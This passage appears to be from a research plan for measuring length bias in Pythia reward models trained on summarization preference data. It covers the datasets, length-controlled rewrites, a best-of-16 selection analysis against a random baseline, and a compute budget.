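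**Models.** The Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters fit on one 80-gigabyte processor, and training can start from the supervised versions that Huang and colleagues released. They trained for one pass over the data, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶. Training both sizes on three datasets with four seeds each takes 24 runs. The larger size matters because their reward models ranked only 63% of validation pairs correctly at 1 billion parameters, compared with 67% at 2.8 billion. Their twelve finished reward models can be used to test the measuring code before any training begins.

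To separate length from content, a language model rewrites 1,000 summaries to be longer without adding facts, and a person checks 100 of them. The researcher should report accuracy separately for pairs where people chose the longer summary and pairs where they chose the shorter one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

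**Effect on selection.** The released 1-billion-parameter supervised policy writes 16 summaries of each of 500 test posts, and the researcher compares the length of the highest-scoring summary with the average. This comparison needs random choice as a baseline. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a reward model picked the longest of five responses for 30.8% of prompts and concludes that length was not the dominant factor, but 30.8% is about one and a half times the 20% expected from random choice. Correlations are harder to interpret because they mix length with quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47, and one rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after a correction to the rewards.

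A reasonable computing budget for the 24 runs is 170 hours, or about one week on a single H100. This estimate is based on the *RewardBench 2* experiments, where one pass with an 8-billion-parameter model took 64 processor-hours. If that pass covered 80,000 pairs, the size of the Skywork data used there, scaling by model size and number of pairs gives about 3 hours for each 1-billion-parameter run and 8.4 hours for each larger one. The 24 runs would then take about 137 hours, and the rest of the budget allows for scoring and a few failed runs. The actual time is probably lower, because a post and its summary together have at most 638 tokens.

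If the model trained on the 50% set still scores the padded rewrites higher, the imbalance in the labels can't fully explain the bias, and the next thing to check is the supervised model that training started from.
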